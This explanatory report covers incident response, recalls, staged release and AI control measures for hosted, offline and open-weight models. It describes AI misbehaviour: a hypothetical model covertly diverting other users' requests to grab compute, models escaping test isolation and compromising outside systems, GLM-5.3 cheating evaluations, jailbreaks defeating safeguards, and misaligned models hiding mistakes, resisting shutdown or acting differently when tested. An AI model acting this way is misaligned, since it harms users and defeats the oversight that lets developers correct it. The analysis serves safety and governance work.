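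O'Brien and his co-authors say the main limit of their plan is that it covers only models people reach through an interface such as an API, where the developer or another "upstream party" still controls access. It leaves out open-source models, for which they call the restrictions "largely unenforceable". They therefore advise developers to keep control over access and to require any partner company that holds the weights to carry out the developer's decisions.

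They don't discuss air-gapped customers, for whom the plan works only if the contract makes the customer part of the response team.

### A response plan in four stages

The developer prepares by listing the ways its model could contribute to a catastrophe, setting thresholds that start a response, and writing down who may decide what. In one example, the threshold is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Staff then call an emergency meeting and decide to keep the model available only to safety-critical customers and return everyone else to the previous generation. Customers also have to prepare; for example, an emergency service that relies on the model needs a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

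A developer can also do most of this for a disconnected model, but a threshold is useless unless someone collects the data that would show when the model reaches it. It also matters more who has the authority to stop the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest sharing that authority, as Toyota does with a cord that lets any worker halt the production line. On an isolated network, the operator's night shift may be the only people able to stop the model, so the plan has to give them the authority to do it.

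In the next stage, monitoring, the developer keeps testing the released model, checks inputs and outputs, and follows reports from users, outside researchers and the press. Analysts sort the resulting alerts into real incidents, approved activity such as security tests, and false alarms. A developer without access to the deployed copies loses some of these sources, but it can still follow press reports and test its own copy, which has the same weights as every unmodified deployed copy. In one of the plan's hypothetical scenarios, journalists discover that people are using agents built on a company's model to destabilise a small country's government, and the company responds by limiting how many prompts customers can send per hour.

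The developer does lose the view across many customers, which another scenario depends on. In it, a model secretly diverts other users' requests to get more computing power for its own task. About 15 per cent of answers are irrelevant, and a person sees only a tenth of those, so complaints amount to roughly 1.5 per cent of answers. An hour later the share of irrelevant answers has doubled, complaints reach 3 per cent, and an automatic limit cuts off all but the most essential customers. Staff compare the irrelevant answers, notice they all concern biology, and shut the model down before the chief executive is awake. Someone with access to only one customer's logs would have seen a few strange answers and might have blamed a bug.

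In the third stage, execution, O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which limits the spread of the damage (for example, by disabling an account), from remediation, which removes the cause (for example, by retraining the model). If a user has already circulated a pathogen design, containment has failed, but remediation can still prevent the next incident. In offline deployments, different organisations often handle the two tasks. A cooperative operator can contain an incident within minutes, but remediation usually has to wait for the developer.

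During recovery, the developer tests the repaired model, ideally with outside help, restores service and works out why nobody caught the problem earlier. It also informs its customers, starting with those whose failure could kill people. A developer that sells to air-gapped sites has a list of customers to contact, but one that publishes weights usually doesn't know who runs them, so it can only post a notice.

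### Which of the corrections still work offline

O'Brien and colleagues list twenty corrections in five groups. For each group, the table adds the powers it needs and what happens to it when the developer has no access.

| Group | Examples | Powers needed | Offline, with a cooperative operator | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Blocking certain users; admitting only approved ones | Blocking | The operator can apply them to its own users | No effect on private copies |
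| Frequency limits | Caps on prompts, users or connected applications | Blocking | The operator can set the caps | Whoever runs a copy sets its limits |
| Capability restrictions | Output filters; limits on autonomy; less text per request; training away a dangerous ability | Blocking; changing | Filters and limits work; retraining waits for the developer | The developer can improve only later versions |
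| Use restrictions | Bans on high-stakes uses; fewer tools; narrower versions of the model | Observing, blocking; changing | Bans and tool limits work; a narrower version waits for the developer | A licence can forbid a use, but breaches are hard to see |
| Shutdown | Removal from the market; cutting the power; deleting the model; no return before an independent review | Withdrawing | The operator can switch off and delete its copy | The developer can stop distributing the model, but not stop its use |

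Only two of the twenty corrections, training away a dangerous ability and producing a narrower version of the model, require new weights. A cooperative operator could in principle apply the other eighteen to its own copy without any connection to the developer, but it may lack the staff. O'Brien and colleagues suggest running the response from a security operations centre, a team that typically works around the clock. A defence ministry may have one for its isolated network, but a small clinic running a model on its own server won't.

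After releasing open weights, a publisher has little control over how the model is used beyond its licence. A review of company safety policies by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence quotes a passage suggesting that publishers can still reduce misuse "to some extent" by trying to enforce their licences. Enforcement might work against a company with a registered address and something to lose, but it is unlikely to work against an anonymous user who never admits to running the model.

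A model that nobody can recall may also force a company to withdraw a different one. *Deployment corrections* describes a further scenario in which someone leaks the weights of Company B's best model, and people use it to write prompts that defeat the filters on Company C's more capable hosted model. Company C can't patch the holes quickly enough. It considers keeping access open for a few approved customers, but fears that users of the leaked model could hack into their accounts. It therefore withdraws its own model entirely, while the leaked one stays in use, and trains better defences using a copy of the leaked model.

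### How ready developers are to pull a model

Even a developer with all four powers may hesitate to use them. O'Brien and colleagues expect that withdrawing a model would break customers' products, drive customers to competitors and perhaps breach contracts that guarantee a minimum level of service. They recommend contract clauses that allow corrections, and exceptions to the service guarantees so that nobody feels pressure to restore a dangerous model.

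Companies' published safety frameworks for handling severe risks also leave the triggers vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified. This second gap matters a great deal for incident response, which is mainly meant to deal with what testing missed.

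The scores measure what companies have published. A company may have detailed internal procedures that it doesn't publish, and a fast response to one incident is weak evidence of the quality of its documents. But an outsider who reads "we will withdraw the model if necessary" in a safety case can't tell from most of these documents which conditions would lead the company to withdraw it.

### Rollbacks and recalls so far

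OpenAI could easily return to an earlier GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had a recent version that worked and customers kept a similar product. It had no such option for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, although Casper and colleagues grant that a developer can make such a model much harder to obtain by ceasing to offer it.

Early withdrawals were also quick. O'Brien and colleagues mention Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Galactica, a science model that Meta pulled after three days because it invented facts. They point out that neither had been available long enough for many products to depend on it, and worry that companies will be slower to withdraw models that customers have built businesses on. A withdrawal can also be partial. Meta took down Galactica's public demonstration, but the weights it had published stayed available.

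In June 2026, a US government order tested how fast a company could withdraw a current model. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, launched days earlier. Anthropic disabled both late on a Friday (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The order applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

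Anthropic cut off Americans as well because it is difficult to restrict use by nationality alone, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). In the table's terms, the government had asked for a user restriction, and Anthropic carried out a shutdown. A company can block only the groups it can identify, and most services have no reason to record their customers' citizenship. A developer that wants to make smaller corrections in an emergency therefore has to collect identifying information beforehand, which takes away some of its customers' privacy.

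The government issued the order because it was concerned about a possible jailbreak of the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain hacking-related tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that by 1 July the government had relaxed the controls and Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5.

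The episode shows that one order to one company can cut off everyone's access to a hosted model within hours, and keep it cut off for nearly three weeks on grounds that the developer disputes. If the weights had been public, such an order could have reached only the publisher and the large hosting companies, and customers with a private copy would not have lost service overnight.

A model can be hard to give up even when a company has its own private copy, however. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees criticised American companies for building on Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and warned that removing the models later would take years. The chairs were arguing for restrictions, so their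 estimate is a warning rather than a measurement, but the difficulty is real. Each company could delete its copy today, but it would then need to find another model, adapt it and test every product that used the old one. The fallback that O'Brien and colleagues ask customers to prepare makes a recall practical, but a company that hosts its own model has no upstream developer to insist that it prepare one.

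### What a monthly connection does to response times

Many devices are online only some of the time. Suppose, as an illustration, that a device sends its logs and receives updates once every 30 days, and that engineers need 3 days to write a patch. If a fault appears at a random moment, the developer sees it in the logs 15 days later on average. The patch is ready 3 days after that, but the device doesn't receive it until the next synchronisation, 30 days after it sent the logs. The fault therefore lasts 45 days on average, compared with 3 days for a hosted model whose developer detects the fault at once.

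| Connection | Average wait for the report | From report to installed patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with immediate detection | 0 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Synchronises weekly | 3.5 days | 7 days | 10.5 days |
| Synchronises every 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Synchronises every 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 135 days |

The 30-day device would miss the one-month correction limit in the example safety case for a hosted assistant. Writing patches faster wouldn't help, because a patch that is ready in one day goes out at the same connection as one that takes three. If the patch took 31 days, it would miss that connection and the average correction time would rise to 75 days.

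Faults can be fixed sooner in a large fleet if its devices connect on different days. If the same fault appears on 1,000 devices at once, the first of them connects after about 43 minutes on average, and if its logs are enough to identify the fault, the patch is ready three days later. Each device then receives the patch at its next connection, which is 15 days away on average, so the fault lasts about 18 days on a typical device and 33 on the last. If analysts need logs from a hundred devices to recognise the pattern, the fix takes about three days longer. A fault that affects only one device is fixed no sooner in a large fleet.

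An attentive operator can save even more time. If the operator notices the fault after a day and calls the developer, the patch is ready on day 4 and arrives on about day 19. If the operator can also connect the device outside its schedule, the patch arrives on day 4. If the operator stops using the faulty function as soon as it notices the fault, people are exposed for only one day, whatever the schedule. The operator then needs a fallback until the patch arrives, because the function is out of service.

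The comparison favors hosted models because it assumes immediate detection. If a developer takes 20 days to find a fault in its own logs, it needs 23 days in all, and the disconnected device with an operator who picks up the telephone would be repaired sooner.

### What European law expects after a product goes on sale

The EU's AI Act makes much of incident response a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a machine. It places most duties on the "provider", the company that puts the system on the market, and some on the "deployer", whoever operates it. A company that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's open-weight model is the provider of that tool, even though it didn't train the model.

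The Act deals with each of the four powers in some form:

- **Logs.** A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically (Article 12). Providers and operators must each keep the logs that are under their control, for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26).
- **Monitoring.** The provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, whether from operators or from other sources (Article 72).
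- **Correction.** A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules must immediately repair, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate (Article 20).
- **Incident reports.** The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure (Article 73).

These duties fit a disconnected system surprisingly well. Providers and operators must keep only the logs "under their control", so the operator of an air-gapped site must keep its records and the provider needn't. Operators must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. An operator that finds a serious incident must inform the provider first, and if it can't reach the provider, it must report the incident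 itself.

When a hospital runs a high-risk diagnostic system on an isolated network, the manufacturer can't monitor it remotely. The hospital keeps the logs, and if it notices that the system has started to miss tumours, it stops using the system and the law requires it to tell the manufacturer. The manufacturer then corrects the system and warns other hospitals. This works if someone at the hospital compares the system's answers with what doctors later find. The Act can require monitoring, but NIST's 2025 workshops suggest that many operators wouldn't know what to look for.

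It also defines a recall as any measure "aiming to achieve" the return of a system or an end to its use, so a provider has to make a serious attempt but needn't succeed with every copy. The attempt will usually work for a machine with a known owner, but if thousands of strangers have copied a piece of software, the provider could satisfy the definition while most copies kept running.

Most of these rules do not apply yet. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis report that an amending law called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product-safety law, such as those in machinery. The delay covers the duties on logs and correction, as well as the operators' duties. Post-market monitoring and incident reporting are in a different chapter, but they apply only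 to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are also postponed. These two duties will therefore probably have little practical effect before the same dates.

The Act exempts developers of general-purpose models with open licences and public weights from some paperwork. They lose that exemption if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay (Article 55), whether or not they have published the weights, although only those who host their models can search their own logs for these incidents.

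### Reporting deadlines in California and New York

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in immediate danger, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

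In both states the deadline depends on what the developer knows. For the device that synchronises every 30 days, the developer learns of a fault after 15 days on average. If the fault is a reportable incident, the developer can then report it to California as late as day 30 and to New York as late as day 18 and still comply. For a private copy of an open-weight model, the developer may never learn of the incident, and then no deadline starts. A company that monitors closely will have more to report than one that doesn't, so companies have a slight incentive not to look unless regulators also ask how they look for incidents.

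California's list of critical safety incidents also fits hosted models best. It has four entries:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk by the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident.
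3. A developer loses control of a model and someone dies or suffers injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody needs to steal them, and a copy running on a private machine has no monitoring to evade. The remaining incidents on the list are actual harm and loss of control, which the developer would probably learn about from the news. The early warnings on the list, where a report might still prevent something worse, come mostly from inside the developer's own systems.

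California offers one way around this. Its Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from the public as well as from developers, so an operator, a hosting company or a victim can report an incident that the developer can't see. How much that helps will depend on whether people outside the industry know they can report incidents and whether the state can judge what they send. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI governance elsewhere. Other governments could cheaply copy the way it treats outside reports.

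### Who has to act when the developer can't

A developer can report an incident it cannot see only if someone else notices it and tells the developer. If the operator is cooperative, the contract can require it to do so. The contract should name the person who reads the logs, the person who may switch the model off, a phone number at the developer that someone answers at night, and the time within which the operator must call. The operator also has to record which version of the model it runs, because a report of misbehavior is of little use to the developer's engineers if they can't tell which version was involved.

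OpenAI has proposed putting part of this into law. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to make developers, hosting companies, operators and users each secure the systems they control. Such a law would match who holds the powers more closely than one aimed at developers alone, and it would reach a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers. It would also suit OpenAI, since it would move some of the responsibility to others. It wouldn't help against a hostile user with a private copy of the model.

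The incident behind the proposal occurred during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, with no outside user involved. OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards, broke through the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face could defend its own network but had no power to stop or change the models attacking it. A victim in that position needs to know whom to contact, but there may be no one to contact about a private copy of an open-weight model.

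A bill in Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm.

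For a hosted model, this would mostly write into law what Anthropic did in June 2026. If the duty covered only the copies developers run themselves, the developer of an open-weight model could comply while every downloaded copy kept working. If it covered all copies, nobody could lawfully publish the weights of a model powerful enough to fall under it, because developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers.

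Governments could also send such orders to companies that rent out computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that most large-scale deployments, including those of open-weight models, run in big data centres. They suggest that cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent a lot of computing power, for example more than 1,000 chips for three months, and keep a direct line to law enforcement. A cloud company could then find and stop a large operation that uses a downloaded model, which the model's developer can't do. A fraudster who needs only one server, or a single graphics card at home, would stay below any such limit.

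## Staged release when the last step cannot be undone

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can look for problems first by letting a few people use the model on its own servers, then many. Until it publishes the weights, the developer holds all four powers, so it can still act on what it learns. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese company Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can't reverse the release.

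Staged release provides information while the decision can still be reversed. How much this helps depends on who takes part in the early stages and whether a bad result would stop the release.

### From smaller models to wider access

OpenAI used the phrase "staged release" in 2019 for GPT-2, an early text-generating model. In February it published the weights, or parameters, of the smallest version, which had 124 million of them. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. In May OpenAI also published a collection of texts from all four versions, so that researchers could train people and software to recognise machine-written text. Each release was irreversible, but it did not commit OpenAI to releasing a larger version, and OpenAI could see how people used one version before deciding about the next.

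Developers now more often keep the model the same and widen access to it. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes release options ranging from fully closed to fully open. Casper and colleagues recommend widening access gradually, so that a developer can notice unexpected uses and revise its safeguards before the weights are public. Testing the same model throughout gives better evidence than the GPT-2 method, because a small model may lack the ability that makes the large one dangerous. Gradual access also keeps outsiders dependent on the developer's servers for longer.

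### What each stage shows the developer

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, proposes a ladder of this kind. People who defend software get the model early, so they can find and patch weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Some may also fine-tune it, as the winning team in a US government contest fine-tuned a model to build a system that finds and fixes software flaws. Vetted safety researchers get white-box access, which lets them examine the model's internal workings. The public gets a monitored version before anyone can download the weights.

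The table adds what the developer can learn at each stage and which of the four powers it keeps.

| Stage | What the developer can learn | Powers it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for vetted defenders | Which weaknesses the model finds in real software; little about hostile users | All four |
| Monitored access for the public | Which jailbreaks and misuse people attempt | All four |
| Hosted fine-tuning | What the model can do after users retrain it, and what they train it on | All four, though users may train refusals away |
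| White-box access for vetted researchers | How and why safeguards fail inside the model | All four if the weights stay on its servers |
| Public weights | Download counts, published variants and outsiders' reports | None over other people's copies |

Hosted fine-tuning most closely resembles open release, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using it as a step towards open weights will usually want to leave the training data unrestricted to see realistic misuse. The developer then hosts some models that users have deliberately made harmful, so it has to watch users closely and be ready to cut them off. Thinking Machines accepts that this stage allows worse misuse than ordinary access does, but argues that it is still less risky than releasing the weights because the host can monitor users and revoke their access. The company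 sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it also has a commercial reason to recommend this stage.

Thinking Machines wants developers to choose, at each point, the most open option that the evidence supports, and to hold a model back if the evidence is poor, so a model doesn't have to reach the last stage of release. The company has not yet settled what evidence should be enough to move a model to a more open stage, or what should stop it from going further.

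### Glasswing and GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company's researchers describe it as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic expected other models to catch up, so it gave access only to trusted defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. These defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

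Outsiders also learned more about the model during this period. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that in May AISI tested a newer version, which completed both of the institute's simulated network attacks. No model had completed the second one before, and this version did so in three of ten attempts. The model had changed within a month of its announcement, so results from the first weeks of a stage may describe an outdated version. A developer about to publish weights would have to repeat its tests on the exact file before releasing it. Anthropic had no such deadline because it keeps its weights private and could widen, narrow or end access at any time.

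On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, according to Axios (2026). Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities, but it writes in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, the model scored 54.4, more than double its predecessor's 24.4.

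Z.ai first let selected security partners try the model in controlled settings. It then opened wider access through its API and later released the weights, which were on Hugging Face by 28 August (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). In the meantime, it published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*), so the release also resembled OpenAI's 2019 method. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying weights on safety grounds before (eWeek, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). The delay did set a precedent, though Wagner is not a fully independent observer, because Concordia later wrote its framework with Z.ai.

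It is less clear what the two weeks achieved. Z.ai announced the length of the delay at the start, before it had the results. The framework records that Z.ai published the weights once evaluations and preparations were complete, which does not mean the model passed the evaluations. Z.ai also used the time to add safeguards against malicious requests, but Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple techniques in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models running with their safeguards, though Anthropic's comparison warrants some care because the company competes with Z.ai.

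The weights had been public for a month when Anthropic published these results on 29 September. The model card at one point listed 410,074 downloads in the preceding month, along with 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. Testing continued, and in October *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on evaluations by the security company Irregular, in which the model succeeded at multistage attacks and, in separate tests, broke its instructions. Z.ai can still use such findings to repair the copy it hosts and to train its next model.

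### How much doubt a clean stage removes

Finding nothing during a stage is good news, but less good than it sounds. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw and that a stage finds 60 per cent of such flaws. Of 100 such models, ten have the flaw and the stage finds it in six. The other 94 pass, and four of them are flawed. The chance of a flaw after a clean stage is therefore

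0.04 / 0.94 = 4.3 per cent

If p is the chance of a flaw before a stage and d is the share of flaws that the stage detects, the chance of a flaw after the stage detects none is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Whether a 4.3 per cent chance of a flaw is acceptable depends on how much harm the flaw would cause. In the earlier illustration of repair times, a failed safeguard added 0.9 units of risk on a hosted model and 29.7 on one that nobody could patch. Multiplying each figure by the chance of a flaw gives the expected harm.

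| Decision | Hosted model | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Release without a stage (10% chance of a flaw) | 0.09 units | 2.97 units |
| Release after a clean stage (4.3% chance) | 0.04 units | 1.26 units |

The stage cuts the expected harm by more than half in both columns. Even so, publishing the weights after a clean stage carries about 14 times the expected harm of hosting the model with no stage. The public model would need four clean stages in a row to get down to that level, each able to find 60 per cent of the flaws that the earlier ones had missed.

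A developer should take the most care just before publishing weights. With the same figures, the stage catches a flaw in six models out of 100. Repairing or withholding those models avoids 1.8 units of harm per model on average when the next step is public weights, but only about 0.05 when the next step is a wider hosted release. A delay that would be excessive for a hosted product can therefore be justified before publishing weights, because nobody will be able to recall them.

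### Misuse that waits for the weights

Repeating a monitored stage helps only if the developer can find problems the last one missed, and it will probably keep missing the same ones. A fraudster who knows that the company reads its logs and will release the weights in two weeks has good reason to wait. Filters also limit what the developer can learn, because a blocked request shows that someone asked but not what they would have done with the answer.

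Suppose that half of all serious flaws appear only when nobody is monitoring, and that the stage finds 60 per cent of the other half. The chance of a flaw after a clean stage is then 7.2 per cent instead of 4.3 per cent. Running more stages of the same kind could never bring it below 5.3 per cent.

Thinking Machines hopes that monitored public access will reveal patterns of misuse that could appear once the controls are removed. It will probably reveal what careless users would do, since they already abuse hosted services despite the logs. Leaving fine-tuning data unrestricted, as Casper and colleagues suggest, should reveal somewhat more, because users then have little need to disguise harmful data to pass a filter. But they still have to give that data to a company that could identify them, and the most serious attackers may not be willing to. The developer can partly make up for this by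 testing what an attacker could do, as Thinking Machines did when it trained its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests before publishing them.

### What the delay gives defenders, and what it costs them

The main argument for staged release in 2026 is that it gives defenders time. Mythos Preview appeared in April and GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so Glasswing's participants had four to five months before a similar tool was public. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The lead may last longer for other hacking skills, but the lags that Barry and AISI measured in 2026 were at most seven months. A developer planning on a one-year head start would therefore be relying on its rivals to slow down.

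Two weeks is short by comparison. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it also opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in open-source software. Of these, 2,383 were still under embargo, meaning that finders were keeping them secret to give maintainers time to fix them (news.baeke.info, 2026). Some may already have had a fix, but after 28 August anyone with enough hardware could use GLM-5.3 to look for the rest.

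Staging would be more convincing if developers agreed on when to move from one stage to the next. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to open a model's weights, and the gaps that Thinking Machines acknowledged a year later suggest little had changed. The framework from Concordia and Z.ai recommends staged or restricted release when risks are tolerable only with extra safeguards, but the developer still has to judge when that is the case. Under a firmer rule, developers would name in advance a result that would stop the release.

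For example, a developer might promise to withhold the weights if a tester could use the model to build a working attack on a current browser. One of Anthropic's researchers later did something close to this with GLM-5.3. According to Vonk, the researcher had the model work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser and supervised it for less than an hour. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. If somebody had obtained that result in August, such a rule would have stopped the release.

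Competition weakens any such promise. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open. A developer that waits may then lose customers without making anyone safer. This objection is strongest when an equally capable open model already exists. It is weaker for a developer in the lead. Z.ai led open-weight developers in hacking, so nobody else had yet given attackers the same capability.

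Some people doubt that the danger was urgent. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites joint British and American tests in July, in which Kimi K3 did not reach the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The most capable closed models, without their safeguards, reached it on an average of 20. The tests were fair evidence about open models at the time, but GLM-5.3's 50 complete attacks made that evidence out of date within weeks.

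Delay also keeps a useful tool from defenders outside the chosen group. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, complains that near-frontier open models had become available to attackers just as defenders were refused Anthropic's best model. Hugging Face had a related problem when it investigated the breach by OpenAI's models. Axios reports that safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so its staff used GLM-5.2 instead. A vetted programme can relax those safeguards for its members, but a company that has just discovered a break-in can't wait for approval to join. Developers could reduce this problem by vetting many more defenders, including small organisations, before an emergency. Each addition also makes it more likely that an attacker gets in under a false name, although on a hosted service the developer can still revoke the attacker's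 access.

### First batches of devices that can still be updated

Manufacturers use a different kind of staged release when they send new software to a small share of their phones or cars first. This works well for a model on a device because the maker can still act on what it learns, and the model stays on the first batch of devices until the maker sends it to more.

Suppose a company has 100,000 devices and sends a new model to 1,000 of them. If a fault affects one device in 300, there is a 96 per cent chance that it will appear in that first batch. When it does, the company stops the rollout, so 99,000 devices never receive the faulty version, and the first 1,000 go back to the old one when they next connect. If the fault affects only one device in 5,000, the chance of seeing it in the first batch is 18 per cent, and the company will probably send the model to everyone. About 20 devices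 will then go wrong, and the company can patch them.

The company has to wait for the reports before expanding the rollout. If each device connects every 30 days, the last of the 1,000 may not install the new model until day 30 or send back its first logs until day 60. A company that expands the rollout after two weeks would do so before any device had reported. On an air-gapped site, the operator can stage the release itself by installing the new version on one machine and keeping the old version on the others.

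A developer can't release downloads to a small first batch of users in the same way. It can restrict them to approved users, an option the framework mentions, but each user then holds a complete copy, and one leak is enough to make the model public. If 50 research groups receive the weights and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 40 per cent.

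## Control measures for models that may be misaligned

Patching and staged release mostly guard against people who misuse a model. But a model may also be misaligned, which means it tends to behave in ways its developers or users did not intend, for example by concealing mistakes or resisting shutdown. Training can produce such a tendency without anyone noticing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. The agent appeared to have learned to collect the coin, but when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

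Tests before release may not reveal the problem either, because leading models now regularly recognise when they are being tested and can behave differently. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect training to leave some gaps, so their plan for Google DeepMind, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, has two lines of defence. The first is to try to train a model with the right goals. The second, often called AI control, is to limit the harm the model could do if that fails.

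### How control works

Control measures restrict and monitor a model much as a bank restricts and monitors an employee it doesn't fully trust. Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. The company gives the agent its own account, which can prepare payments but can't add a new supplier. A log records everything the agent does. A separate program checks each payment before it goes out and passes anything odd to an accountant. If the accountant finds that the agent has been overpaying one supplier, the company can switch the agent off.

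This arrangement needs the powers to observe, block and withdraw, but it relies less on the power to change the model. Shah and colleagues would like developers to be able to repair a particular failure at very short notice, but they describe continual learning for large agents as a mostly open problem. In continual learning, developers keep training a model on what happens in use. Even a developer that hosts its model may have to restrict or withdraw a misaligned model instead of fixing it. A control plan therefore loses less than a plan built on fast repair when patches stop.

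In Google DeepMind's plan, the safety argument for control is that if the model produced harmful outputs, "we would notice and take corrective action that prevents the harm". Here "we" is the developer, which also runs the model. When the model runs on a customer's machine, the customer has to notice and correct the problem. Shah and colleagues suggest testing the argument with a red team, which trains or prompts the model to attempt a harmless stand-in for the harm and checks whether the controls stop it. The result covers only the controls that the team tested, so an operator that replaces review by an accountant with a weekly spot check needs a new test.

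*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which aims to keep humans in meaningful control as companies develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Microsoft intends the code to guide model development from 2027, so it is not yet evidence that control works. A code like this can shape training, and a model that has learned to accept correction and shutdown keeps that trait on a disconnected machine. However, further training can remove the trait, and the second line of defence exists because the first training may never have produced it.

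The table applies the audit test to each part of a control system.

| Part | Powers it uses | Offline, with a cooperative operator | Public weights, with an adversarial operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of what the model does | Observing | Work if someone on site reads them | The operator can turn them off |
| Independent check by another program | Observing, blocking | Works if a good enough checker fits on local hardware | The operator can leave it out |
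| Human review | Observing, blocking | Local staff can do it; the developer's specialists can't | Nobody but the operator can do it |
| Restricted permissions and physical limits | Blocking | Hold without a connection | The operator chooses the limits |
| A way to stop the model | Withdrawing | Works if someone is present and there is a safe fallback | Only the operator can use it |

### Limits that hold without anyone watching

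Among control measures, permissions and physical limits work best offline because someone can set them in advance. An AI agent can often have tighter limits than a human employee because it does a narrower job. Shah and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that can read the internet but write only to a short list of sites, a restriction that would be impractical for a human engineer. A robot's maker can cap the speed and force of its motors in a controller that the model can't reprogram, or the operator can put a fence around the machine. Such limits have to be outside the model so that they work even if it ignores instructions. For example, a model can't open a valve that has no motor, even if it disregards an instruction to leave the valve closed.

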